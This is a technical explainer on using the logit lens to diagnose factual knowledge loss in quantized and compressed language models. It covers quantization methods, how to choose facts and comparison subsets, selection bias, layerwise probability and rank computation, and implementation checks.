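# Using the logit lens to diagnose knowledge loss in compressed language models

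## What the logit lens reads and what compression changes

The logit lens shows what a language model would predict at each of the layers that make up its computation. Normally, only the last layer's result goes through the output step, which turns numbers into a choice of word. The logit lens applies that same step to the results of earlier layers. It comes from interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, and researchers have begun to use it to find out why compressed models get facts wrong.

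Compression reduces a trained model's size or the computing resources it needs to run. Many models store each weight (a number set during training) in 16 bits, and a compressed version may use 4 bits or fewer, or drop some weights. The compressed model usually still writes fluently, but its facts are less reliable. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025), a study of Llama and Qwen models at 8 and 4 bits, found that compression generally reduces factual recall somewhat, more so in the smaller models of a family, and occasionally improves it. Knowledge loss means that the compressed model fails, whatever the cause, to give a fact that the full-precision (uncompressed 16-bit) model gave.

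### From prompt to prediction

Most current language models use a kind of network called a decoder. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a decoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. The embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 numbers and the network has 48 layers.

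Each layer makes two additions to the stream. Attention computes an update for a position from the vectors at that position and the ones before it, so it can carry information from "France" to "is". A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately, then computes another update. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe attention as mainly routing information between positions, and MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts. Leaving out the normalization that each component applies to its own input, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

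$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the attention and MLP updates of layer $k$. No layer overwrites the stream. To remove something, a layer has to add its opposite.

The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, above "is". Final normalization brings this vector to a standard size. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token (50,257 in GPT-2), then turns the normalized vector into one score, or logit, for each token. The logit for "Paris" is the dot product of the normalized vector with the row for "Paris".

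Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary held only "Paris", "Lyon" and "a", with logits of 12, 10 and 9, the probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 percent. "Paris" is the target token, which is the first or only token of the correct answer.

### Decoding before the last layer

The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to an intermediate residual vector. For the example prompt, the lens can take the vector at "is" after layer 10, skip the remaining layers, and compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax and sorting then give the probability and rank of "Paris" at that layer. Repeating this at every layer gives an answer curve, which plots the target token's probability or rank against layer. The method needs no extra training, but its exact formula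 depends on some settings.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the lens in a 2020 blog post on GPT-2, *interpreting GPT*. GPT-2 uses a single matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and, transposed, to turn vectors back into token scores. Since the matrix makes sense of the vectors at both ends of the network, nostalgebraist tried it on the ones in between. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later ones gave words of the right type, then better guesses, and the distribution often came close to the final one well before the last layer. Some guesses did not survive. After the words "model with 175", an intermediate layer's top candidate was "million", while the model ended up predicting a comma. (The text went on with "billion".)

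*interpreting GPT* offers two reasons to expect the logit lens to work. First, each layer computes $x + f(x)$, so it can easily leave the vector unchanged, and the layers tend to share one set of directions unless training favours a switch. Second, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Together, these make it plausible that a half-finished prediction already lies partly along the directions that the unembedding uses.

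An answer that ranks low in the logit lens may still be present in the model, in a form that the unembedding does not pick up. A network could perform exactly GPT-2's computation but rotate the vector at the start of every layer. It would lose no information, but the lens would print gibberish. Something milder happens in GPT-2 itself. Given a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word ranks low in the lens until the very last layers. The model must have carried the word in some form to copy it. *Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024) notes that the lens works poorly in general on some models, including BLOOM and OPT-125M.

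### What compression does to the weights

Quantization stores weights, and sometimes activations (the vectors the model computes as it runs), as numbers with fewer bits. The simplest method is round-to-nearest. In the version in *LQ-LoRA* (2023), $b$ bits allow the integers from $-2^{b-1}$ to $2^{b-1}-1$. For each block of weights, the method divides the largest absolute value by $2^{b-1}-1$ to get a scale, then divides every weight by that scale and rounds to the nearest integer. Multiplying each integer by the scale gives back an approximate weight.

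Suppose a block holds four weights, and the largest is 0.70. The scale is 0.70/7 = 0.10 at 4 bits and 0.70/1 = 0.70 at 2 bits.

| Original weight | 4-bit integer | 4-bit value | 2-bit integer | 2-bit value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| −0.42 | −4 | −0.40 | −1 | −0.70 |
| 0.18 | 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.06 | −1 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

With inputs of 1, 1, 2 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.58 for the original weights, 0.60 for the 4-bit weights and 0 for the 2-bit weights. Other inputs would give different errors, but the pattern is typical of such coarse grids. The 4-bit block stays close to the original, while the 2-bit version rounds two of the four weights to zero and inflates another. Outliers increase the error by widening the rounding step. A fifth weight of 2.80 in the same block would widen the 4-bit step to 0.40, and both 0.18 and −0.06 would round to zero. This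 is why practical methods give each small block its own scale.

The common methods differ mainly in how they limit this damage.

- **Round-to-nearest** treats each weight by itself, as in the table.
- **GPTQ**, from Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the ones still to come so that they offset each error, using a small sample of text to estimate which errors matter.
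- **AWQ**, from Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, scales up the weights that meet large activations before rounding them, and scales the matching inputs down, which shrinks the relative error on those weights.
- **NormalFloat**, from Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, replaces the evenly spaced grid with levels at the quantiles of a normal distribution, because trained weights roughly follow one.
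- **Pruning** removes weights, neurons, attention heads or whole layers.
- **Distillation** trains a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

The choice of quantization method can matter as much as the number of bits. Frantar and colleagues measured the perplexity of the language model OPT-175B, a score for how badly it predicts running text. Perplexity was 8.34 in full precision. At 3 bits, it rose to 8.68 with GPTQ and to about 7,300 with round-to-nearest.

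Quantization usually leaves some parts of a model at higher precision. Weight-only methods leave the activations in 16 bits, and with NormalFloat the model converts its weights back to 16 bits for each multiplication. The methods compared in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) all leave the normalization weights unquantized, and Frantar and colleagues also kept the embeddings and output layer of their 3-bit OPT-175B in 16 bits. If the final normalization and the unembedding are the same in the original and compressed models, any difference between their logit lens readings comes from the residual stream. This is worth checking for each model, because the two can differ. *Linger and Lose* (2026) put the embedding and the output head in 4 bits in every low-bit model it trained, so compression altered the lens as well as the residual stream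 it is applied to. A distilled model also normally has its own unembedding.

### Three ways to lose an answer

Suppose the compressed model completes the prompt with "Lyon" instead of "Paris". The fact may no longer be in the weights, so no layer adds anything in the direction of "Paris". Or the model may retrieve the fact too weakly, so the right layers still add "Paris" to the residual stream, but not strongly or precisely enough to make it the top prediction. Or the model may retrieve the fact well enough that "Paris" ranks first at some intermediate layer, but later layers raise "Lyon" above it.

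These cases are hard to distinguish from the output alone. In the three-word vocabulary, "Paris" had a logit of 12 and "Lyon" had 10. The model answers "Lyon" if compression lowers "Paris" to 9.5, but also if it leaves "Paris" at 12 and raises "Lyon" to 12.5. Both count as one wrong answer in an accuracy score. The rank of "Paris" in the final output is slightly more informative, since second place suggests a narrower failure than place 20,000, but it does not show whether "Paris" ranked first at an earlier layer.

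Perplexity is an even less direct measure of knowledge loss. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a text, so gains on some tokens can offset losses on others. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) points out that adding any amount of symmetric noise to the log-probabilities leaves perplexity unchanged. Perplexity can also miss damage inside the model. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits. Perplexity improved slightly, but 18.7% of the active features that a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting internal vectors into separate components) had found in the original model were degraded.

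Perplexity ranks compression settings fairly well by how much factual knowledge they remove, but it understates the loss. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, quantized the activations of four models to 4 bits. With the best-tuned settings, perplexity rose by 6–16% while accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10–23%. In 33 of 34 comparisons between settings on the same model, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more answers. The losses fell mostly on rare facts. A model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other three models gave as one that all three gave.

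Chang and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with quantization doing somewhat less damage on questions about obscure entities. They quantized weights rather than activations and measured rarity by an entity's popularity, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, counting lost facts doesn't show how the model lost them.

One way to investigate why a compressed model loses answers is to test what restores them. *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (Hoang, Cho and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "forgotten" knowledge, which the model would have to learn again, from "displaced" knowledge, which a better input could still recover. A 3-bit Llama-7B scored 33.0% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Training small additional weight matrices raised the score to 34.9% at best, while trained prompts, which leave the model's weights unchanged, raised it to 36.4%. Hoang and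 colleagues concluded that displacement is the better description. The evidence is suggestive but thin. The average gain over nine tasks was about one percentage point, and the prompts were trained on some 41 million tokens, so we cannot tell from a recovered answer where the original computation went wrong.

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens and other tools to look inside quantized models, with prompts built on templates such as "The capital of [X] is". They propose two failure modes. In signal degradation, the answer still forms, but too weakly to become the model's top prediction. In computation collapse, components stop working and the answer never forms.

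These modes do not correspond one to one with the three explanations for "Lyon". Signal degradation covers both weak retrieval and a competing answer overtaking the correct one in late layers. If "Paris" stays unreadable at every layer, compression may have erased the fact or broken the components that would have retrieved it.

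## Choosing the facts, prompts and comparison groups

An answer curve can help tell these explanations apart only if the fact suits the method. The lens reads one token at one position, so the fact needs a single agreed answer. That answer has to be the next thing the model would write, and its first token has to identify it.

### Prompts that end just before the answer

Zhou and colleagues took their facts from ParaRel, a 2021 dataset that states each fact in several wordings. A ParaRel fact has a subject, a relation and an answer, such as France, capital and Paris. For each of 39 relations, they chose one template that naturally ends with the answer and ended the prompt just before the answer. With [X] standing for the subject, examples are "[X] was born in", "[X] is a citizen of", "The capital of [X] is" and "The profession of [X] is".

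The prompts for a relation differ only in their subject. They all end with the same word, and the last token of the subject, a position that matters for retrieving facts, is easy to find. This makes it reasonable to average the readings over many facts.

These templates still allow more than one sensible continuation. The model may produce a year after "was born in", or "a" before "physicist" after "The profession of Marie Curie is". The target token then ranks below that continuation, and the fact appears to be missing from the model. Zhou and colleagues analysed only facts that the full-precision model completes correctly, which removes such cases from the baseline, but the compressed model can still produce new ones. If it switches from "Paris" to "a", the fact counts as lost, just as if it had switched to "Lyon". It helps to read the wrong answers and count how many are of the right type.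 Relations with several true answers cause a similar problem, since a person can have two professions or two citizenships.

Many ParaRel paraphrases put the answer first, as in "[Y] is the capital of [X]". To include these, Zhou and colleagues wrapped each sentence in an instruction to fill in the blank, ending with "The missing word is:". For four relations, they reported how many facts the model got right with at least one wording, with more than half of the wordings, and with all of them. This is a good test of whether the model still gets a fact right when the wording changes. The layer readings are harder to interpret, because the wrapped prompt ends in a colon and the model has to look back across an instruction, so each wording needs its own full-precision curve as a baseline.

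### The first token of the answer

Many answers take several tokens, and the target token is only the first. If "New" begins both "New Delhi" and "New York", a high probability for "New" doesn't show which city the model is about to name. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes such collisions in reasoning problems. When the answer is 49 and its first token is "4", the probability of "4" overstates the model's commitment to 49, because other answers also begin with "4". Years are especially prone to these collisions. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so 1946 and 1961 both begin with "1".

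A simple precaution is to list the first token of every answer in a relation and set aside any facts whose answers share one. Each model family needs its own list, because tokenizers differ. The list should use the form of each answer that follows a space, since " Paris" and "Paris" are usually different tokens. Quantization normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so the target token stays the same.

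Keeping only single-token answers would be simpler, but it would bias the sample towards common names, which tokenizers are less likely to split. It may also be unnecessary. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applied the Jacobian lens, a fitted lens, to concepts of two to four tokens. The first token remained readable in the middle layers regardless of the concept's length, and the models could complete the concept when given that token and the context. A compressed model might still get the first token right but a later one wrong, so the full answers need scoring as well.

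The opposite problem occurs when one answer has several names. "United States", "USA" and "America" begin with different tokens, and *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites earlier work in which errors often came from probability spread over such variants. If compression moves probability from "United" to "America", the curve for "United" falls even though the model has lost no knowledge. Summing the probabilities of all acceptable first tokens avoids this problem.

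### Checking the answers before looking inside

It is worth checking that the compressed model works as expected before computing any curves. *Through a Compressed Lens* illustrates why. The study tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 on 9,696 queries from LRE, another dataset of subjects, relations and answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in full precision and with three common compression methods, one of them from the software library bitsandbytes.

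| Model | Full precision | bitsandbytes, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.25 | 60.72 | 60.10 | 60.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.08 | 70.33 | 25.20 | 70.61 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.45 | 70.47 | 71.25 | 71.47 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.26 | 76.76 | 76.77 | 76.72 |

Eleven of the twelve compressed models lost between one and about three percentage points, while the 14B model with 4-bit GPTQ lost 48. Its losses were uneven. It fell from 58% to 2% on company CEOs and from 59% to 1% on people's mothers, but only from 96% to 92% on the languages of countries. Someone who started with the logit lens curves, before checking these scores, could easily base a theory of knowledge loss on this one unusual model.

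A fault is more likely. The other two methods each lowered the 14B model's score by less than three points, and GPTQ did no unusual harm at the other sizes. The 14B GPTQ model also did well on other tests in the same study. It scored 78.5% on eSNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 69.5% in full precision. On questions that combine two facts, it scored 23.3%, compared with 24.7% in full precision. These results suggest a problem with the configuration of the recall test, or with a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that fails only under some conditions. The study does not explain the drop. The net loss was 4,643 correct answers, compared with 267 for bitsandbytes and 240 for AWQ, so a failure subset drawn from this model would consist mostly of facts that the other 4-bit versions still recalled.

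Measuring accuracy separately for each relation can also reveal problems with the test. In the same study, every model scored 0% on presidents' birth years and election years, regardless of size or precision. A 72-billion-parameter model that gets every capital city right almost certainly knows some of these dates, so the scoring is probably at fault.

### The robust and failure subsets

Once the behaviour looks plausible, researchers can divide the facts by outcome. Zhou and colleagues started with the facts that each full-precision model got right. The facts that the 4-bit GPTQ version of the same model also got right formed the robust subset, and those it got wrong formed the failure subset.

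| Model | Right in full precision | Robust subset | Failure subset | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7,777 | 5,661 | 2,116 | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,055 | 3,558 | 497 | 12.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4,294 | 3,787 | 507 | 11.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6,375 | 5,601 | 774 | 12.1% |

Llama lost more than twice the share of facts that the others did, but it may not be more sensitive to quantization, because each row covers a different set of facts. Llama got nearly twice as many right as Qwen before quantization, and the extra ones may be harder. The Mistral and Gemma models were also instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests, while Llama was a base model, which may be better suited to completing unfinished sentences. A fair comparison would use only facts that all four models got right at full precision.

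The split does allow a useful comparison within each model, and Zhou and colleagues plotted layer curves separately for the two subsets. They did not make a separate split for the 2-bit models, which failed on everything.

### What selection does to the failure subset

The failure subset contains only facts that the full-precision model gets right and the 4-bit model gets wrong, so it is expected that the 4-bit model gives the correct answer a lower final probability. Choosing facts this way also exaggerates the damage from compression.

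Suppose the correct answer leads its closest rival by 1 logit for each of 1,000 facts, and compression changes each lead by a normally distributed random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lead turns negative for about 159 facts, which become the failure subset. The average change is zero over all 1,000 facts but about −1.5 in the failure subset, because that subset includes only facts whose lead fell by more than 1 logit. A second compressed model with independent errors would get about 134 of those 159 facts right without any repair.

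Real quantization methods make far more similar errors than those in the example. When Zhou and colleagues tested a 4-bit AWQ version of Llama on the failure subset that GPTQ had defined, it got 28.17% right, and a 3-bit version got 18.01%. Independent errors, as in the example, would have given 84%. Chang and colleagues likewise found that errors on web text had an average correlation of 0.82 across 50 pairs of methods. So the failure subset does contain many facts that are fragile under quantization in general. Some of the 28% may reflect a better method, but changing the quantizer alone can still recover a good part of the subset. This makes 28% a better baseline than zero for the repair scores that Zhou and colleagues report on these facts.

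Selection constrains the results at intermediate layers less than those at the final layer. The definition doesn't determine whether "Paris" ranked first at any intermediate layer, or at which layer the compressed model fell behind. Selection still biases these readings somewhat, because an error that lowers the final score may already be present several layers earlier.

The facts in the two subsets probably also differed before compression. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* found that compression mostly changed answers to multiple-choice questions when the original model gave its top two options similar probabilities. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a similar result for 4-bit GPTQ, which did the most harm where the full-precision model was already unsure. A weak curve on the failure subset may therefore have been weak before compression. Each subset's curve should be compared with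 the full-precision curve for the same subset. Ideally, each lost fact should also be compared with a kept fact from the same relation that had a similar probability before compression.

### Groups and controls that make the comparison fairer

Zhou and colleagues' two subsets leave out facts that the full-precision model gets wrong. The model gets some of these right after compression, and they make a useful comparison group for the facts it loses. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* reports that 4-bit GPTQ changed 9.3% of Llama-2-7B's correct answers and 15.3% of its incorrect ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Across the study, gains and losses in correct answers roughly cancelled out.

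Models are less likely to gain correct answers by luck on open questions. Sathyanarayanan and Xu asked each model 2,000 open questions and found that the best 4-bit activation setting lost 139–164 correct answers and gained 44–58. The questions gained form the reverse group, which is smaller than the failure subset but large enough to examine. On the failure subset, the correct answer may rise through the layers of the 4-bit model and then lose to a rival. If the full-precision model shows the same pattern on the reverse group, the pattern may be typical of narrowly wrong answers rather than specific to quantization.

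Held-out paraphrases address another part of the selection problem. One wording determines which facts enter the failure subset, and another is used to plot the curves, so the selection doesn't fix either model's score on the second wording. If the 4-bit model fails again while the full-precision model succeeds, the loss probably concerns the fact rather than the wording. If the 4-bit model now answers correctly, it probably failed by only a small margin on the first wording.

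A control token helps show whether compression has damaged one fact or weakened predictions generally. For "The capital of France is", the control could be "Rome", the correct answer to another prompt in the same relation. If "Paris" and "Rome" both lose probability in the middle layers, the model may be giving less probability to capitals in general. If only "Paris" falls, the damage is more specific. The control has to be chosen before looking at the compressed model's output. The model's actual wrong answer, "Lyon", is also worth tracking, but it makes a poor control because the model could only have given it if it outranked "Paris".

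Some answers also change without any compression, because rounding differences between software versions or batch sizes can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. This can happen even when the model always picks its most probable token. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes earlier work that counted only the changes from quantization beyond those caused by a different inference engine, a restart or another batch size. Running the full-precision model twice under different conditions gives this baseline and takes little extra compute. Any fact whose answer changes between the two runs is best left out.

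### Which facts suffer most

The choice of facts affects how much loss a test finds. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, the 7B model still recalled all the capital cities it knew under every compression method, but 4-bit GPTQ lowered its accuracy from 66% to 59% on athletes' positions and from 39% to 34% on people's mothers. The study found larger losses in relations where the original model was not already near its ceiling, so a test of capitals alone would miss most of the damage.

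The evidence on rare facts is mixed. Chang and colleagues' result for obscure entities comes from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about entities of known popularity. In a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model quantized to 3 bits, accuracy fell most, by more than 10 points, for entities with popularity scores of roughly 600 to 63,000. It fell least for the most and least popular entities.

These figures count all questions, including those the model got wrong even before compression, so accuracy on rare entities was already low and could not fall far. If accuracy drops from 10% to 6% on rare entities and from 50% to 38% on better-known ones, the second drop is three times as large in percentage points. Yet the model has lost 40% of the facts it knew about rare entities and only 24% of those it knew about the others.

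Studies that start from the facts a model knew before compression find that rare facts are more likely to be lost. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found such a gap between rare and widely known facts. It remained among facts that a model had given with similar confidence, though in the weakest of their four models the ratio was only about two to one. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) compressed the tables in which some recent models store information about short word sequences. Among PopQA questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly, new errors were more likely on less popular ones.

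The choice of denominator cannot fully explain how compression affects obscure and popular facts differently. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the same kind of table in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 1 bit, and accuracy fell by 6.24 points for the least popular quarter of PopQA entities and 1.51 points for the most popular. This is the reverse of Chang and colleagues' pattern for obscure entities, even though both studies counted points over all questions. The results may differ because Chen, Li and colleagues compressed only these tables, which hold much of the model's knowledge of rare entities. Chang and colleagues also found that performance fell less on unusual web text than on ordinary text, using a measure with no right-or-wrong threshold.

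Among facts that a model demonstrably knew before compression, the evidence on balance suggests that rare ones are more likely to be lost. The failure subset is therefore likely to contain more obscure subjects than the robust subset, so the two subsets need to be matched on popularity as well as on relation and initial probability.

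## Computing the answer's probability and rank at each layer

With the facts and comparison groups chosen, the next step is to compute an answer curve for each fact, once in the full-precision model and once in the compressed one. Every point on the curve comes from the same formula:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual vector at the last position of the prompt after layer $\ell$, Norm is the model's final normalization, $W_U$ is the unembedding, and $p_\ell$ holds the resulting token probabilities. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025), which presents a toolkit for Llama and Qwen models, gives this formula. Fitted lenses, such as the one in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), first pass $h_\ell$ through a learned map.

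In most current models, attention and MLPs only add to the residual stream, so skipping a layer is the same as setting its two updates to zero. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes, $p_\ell$ is therefore exactly the output that the model would give if every update after layer $\ell$ were zero. The chess-playing network in that study also normalizes the stream itself after each addition, so the study zeroed the later updates but kept the later normalizations.

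### A three-token example

Suppose the residual stream has three entries and the vocabulary has three tokens. The unembedding rows are (2, 0, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 0, 2) for "the". The final normalization is RMSNorm, and its learned weights, called gains, all equal 1.

After the last layer, the state is (2.0, 0.5, 0.8). Its squared entries have a mean of 4.89/3 = 1.63, so the root mean square is 1.277. Dividing by this gives (1.567, 0.392, 0.627), and the unembedding doubles each entry to give logits of 3.13, 0.78 and 1.25. Raising $e$ to these powers gives 22.94, 2.19 and 3.50, which add up to 28.63. The probability of "Paris" is 22.94/28.63, or about 0.80.

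The table repeats the calculation for two earlier layers and for a degraded last state, which represents the compressed model. The last two columns give the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread.

| State | Paris | Rome | "the" | Rank of Paris | Paris − Rome | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: (0.2, 0.1, 1.0) | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
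| Layer 2: (0.8, 0.3, 0.9) | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 2 | 1.40 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3: (2.0, 0.5, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 1 | 2.35 | 0.63 |
| Layer 3, degraded: (1.0, 0.5, 1.1) | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

The compressed model's top prediction is "the", although it still gives "Paris" three times the probability of "Rome". Its last logit-lens reading is close to the full-precision model's reading one layer earlier.

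Every figure in the table depends only on the direction of the state. Doubling all three entries would also double the root mean square, so the figures would stay the same.

### From prompt to stored readings

The procedure for a set of facts is short.

```
for each model (full-precision, compressed):
    for each fact (prompt, target):
        run the prompt
        h[1..L] = raw residual vectors at the last prompt token,
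                  one after each layer
        for l = 1 to L:
            z       = W_U · Norm(h[l])       # float32, Norm once
            logp[l] = z[target] − logsumexp(z)
            rank[l] = 1 + count(z > z[target])
        check that z at layer L matches the model's own logits
        store logp and rank
summarize each layer over the same facts in both models
```

The logsumexp function adds up the exponentials of all the logits and takes the logarithm of the sum. Subtracting the result from the target's logit gives the log of the target's softmax probability.

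When prompts of different lengths run in one batch, software pads the shorter ones to equal length. If the padding is on the right, the last position of a short prompt holds a padding token instead of the last prompt token, and the lens reads the wrong vector. Padding on the left avoids this.

If several tokens can begin a correct answer, the answer's probability is the sum of theirs, and its rank can be that of the highest-ranked token. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), a library that gives many model families one interface, tracks the first token of each answer with and without the leading space. Without the space, the first token of "London" may be "Lon", which can begin other words. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), a study of why a model uses words that its instructions forbid, applies a stricter test to the final output. It multiplies the probability of each spelling by the probability that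 the word ends there, so "Paris" counts but "Parisian" does not. This test is a useful addition at the last layer, but it requires another run of the model for each spelling.

Storing the residual vectors is better than storing the full distributions, because they take less space and any measure can be recomputed from them later. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the distributions for one prompt take about 16 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. For the 7,777 facts that Zhou and colleagues' Llama model got right, the distributions take about 128 gigabytes, while the residual vectors take about 4 gigabytes.

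### Where to read the stream

The pseudocode reads the residual stream after each complete layer. Some studies read it mid-layer, after attention but before the MLP. Chang and colleagues did this in both full-precision and quantized models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, read the stream before attention and again before the MLP. Two readings per layer can show which component changed the answer's rank. But a mid-layer reading in the last layer leaves out the final MLP, so it will not match the model's output.

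*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also applies the lens to individual attention and MLP updates, to look for signs of false answers. This shows which tokens an update favours but not how strongly, because normalization removes differences in size. Updates of (0.02, 0, 0.01) and (2, 0, 1), for example, give identical readings. If compression shrinks an MLP's update towards "Paris" to a hundredth of its former size, the update's separate reading will therefore look unchanged.

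Layer numbers may not match across studies. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* documentation for the Transformers library describes a list of hidden states with one entry for the embedding and one for each layer. A 32-layer model therefore returns 33 entries, and with the embedding as entry 0, entry 20 is the stream after 20 layers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) drops the embedding and counts from zero, so its layer 20 is the stream after 21 layers. If the scripts for the original and compressed models count differently, the mismatch could look like a one-layer delay in the compressed model.

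### Which output weights, and at what precision

The final normalization and unembedding together form the model's output head. The compressed model's own head is the natural default, because it shows what that model would answer from each layer. If its head differs from the original model's, as with the 4-bit heads in *Linger and Lose*, it also helps to read the compressed model's states through the original head. If "Paris" ranks fourth through the 4-bit head but first through the original one, the residual stream still carries the answer and the damage is in the head. This comparison is impossible if a distilled model's vectors have a different length, and meaningless if the compression method has changed the stream's coordinates.

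The projection should run in float32, the standard 32-bit format. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Logits of 20.02 and 20.05 both round to 20, so their tokens tie. The rule in the pseudocode gives both tokens the better rank, while a sorting function may put either one first.

Using float32 at this step cannot undo rounding in earlier layers. When Rana ran the same prompt through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in different batches in bfloat16, the next-token probability changed by a median of 0.003. For one prompt in ten, it changed by at least 0.04, and the largest change among 250 prompts was 0.18. A difference of 0.02 between the original and compressed models on a single fact is therefore weak evidence of knowledge loss. Running prompts one at a time in both models removes differences in batching, but not other rounding differences.

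### Checking the code against the model's output

After the last layer, the lens has no updates left to skip, so it must reproduce the model's output. The standard check compares the lens's logits at this layer with the model's, and Rana runs it on every prompt. They should match almost exactly if both calculations use the same precision, but small rounding differences are normal if the lens projects in float32 and the model in 16 bits.

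This check catches many mistakes, including reading the wrong token position, omitting the gains, or using the other model's head. It also catches steps that the formula leaves out. For instance, Gemma-2 passes its logits through a function that limits their size, which changes the probabilities but not the order of the tokens.

A common bug is to normalize the last hidden state twice. Hugging Face warns that some models normalize or otherwise process this state before returning it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that in version 5.19.0 of the library, the Llama and Qwen2 code applies the final normalization to the last entry but leaves the others after the embedding raw. A loop that normalizes every entry therefore causes the bug. The first version of Rana's paper contained this error, and Rana reran all the experiments after correcting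 it and several others.

In the three-token example, a second normalization would change nothing, because the gains are all 1 and the vector already has a root mean square of 1. In real models, the gains vary. With a gain of 0.6 on the first entry, the correct reading of (2.0, 0.5, 0.8) puts "Paris" first with a probability of 0.54. Normalizing twice applies the 0.6 twice, and "Paris" drops to second place with 0.36, behind "the" with 0.43. On an answer curve, this bug looks like a late layer lowering the probability of a correct answer.

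Leaving out the normalization altogether is harder to catch. The logit lens pseudocode in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) multiplies each hidden state by the output matrix without normalizing it. Zhou and colleagues also describe projecting the hidden state directly through $W_U$, though their code may still normalize it. With Hugging Face's list of hidden states for a Llama model, this formula passes the last-layer check because the last entry is already normalized, but every earlier reading is wrong. In the example, the probability of "Paris" after layer 1 would be 0.15 instead of 0.06. Its rank would still be right, but only because the gains are equal.

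A second check closes this gap by setting the last layer's attention and MLP updates to zero, running the model, and comparing its output with the lens reading one layer earlier. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains why the two should agree. The check also exposes layer numbers that are off by one.

Both checks are worth repeating after every software update. Dumas reports that since version 4.54 of Transformers, Qwen and Llama layers have returned a plain tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple containing one, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code that took the first item of the tuple would now take the first prompt of the batch. Dumas's library tests the shapes of these outputs whenever it loads a model. It also runs the original Hugging Face model rather than a reimplementation, which can produce slightly different numbers.

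### Probability, rank, logit difference and entropy

Probability is the most familiar measure, but it hides early progress. If "Paris" rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, a plot of its probability still looks flat near zero. The log-probability shows the rise clearly, so the pseudocode stores it. Both measures depend on the logits of every other token in the vocabulary, so "Paris" can lose probability only because "the" gained some.

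Rank shows how close the target is to being the answer, since a model that always picks its most probable token outputs the top-ranked one. But rank doesn't show how far apart the tokens' probabilities are. In the example, "Paris" ranks second after both layer 1 and layer 2, although its probability rises from 0.06 to 0.39. A token ranked first may have a probability of 0.20 or 0.99. Far down the list, however, a small change in logit can move a token past thousands of others.

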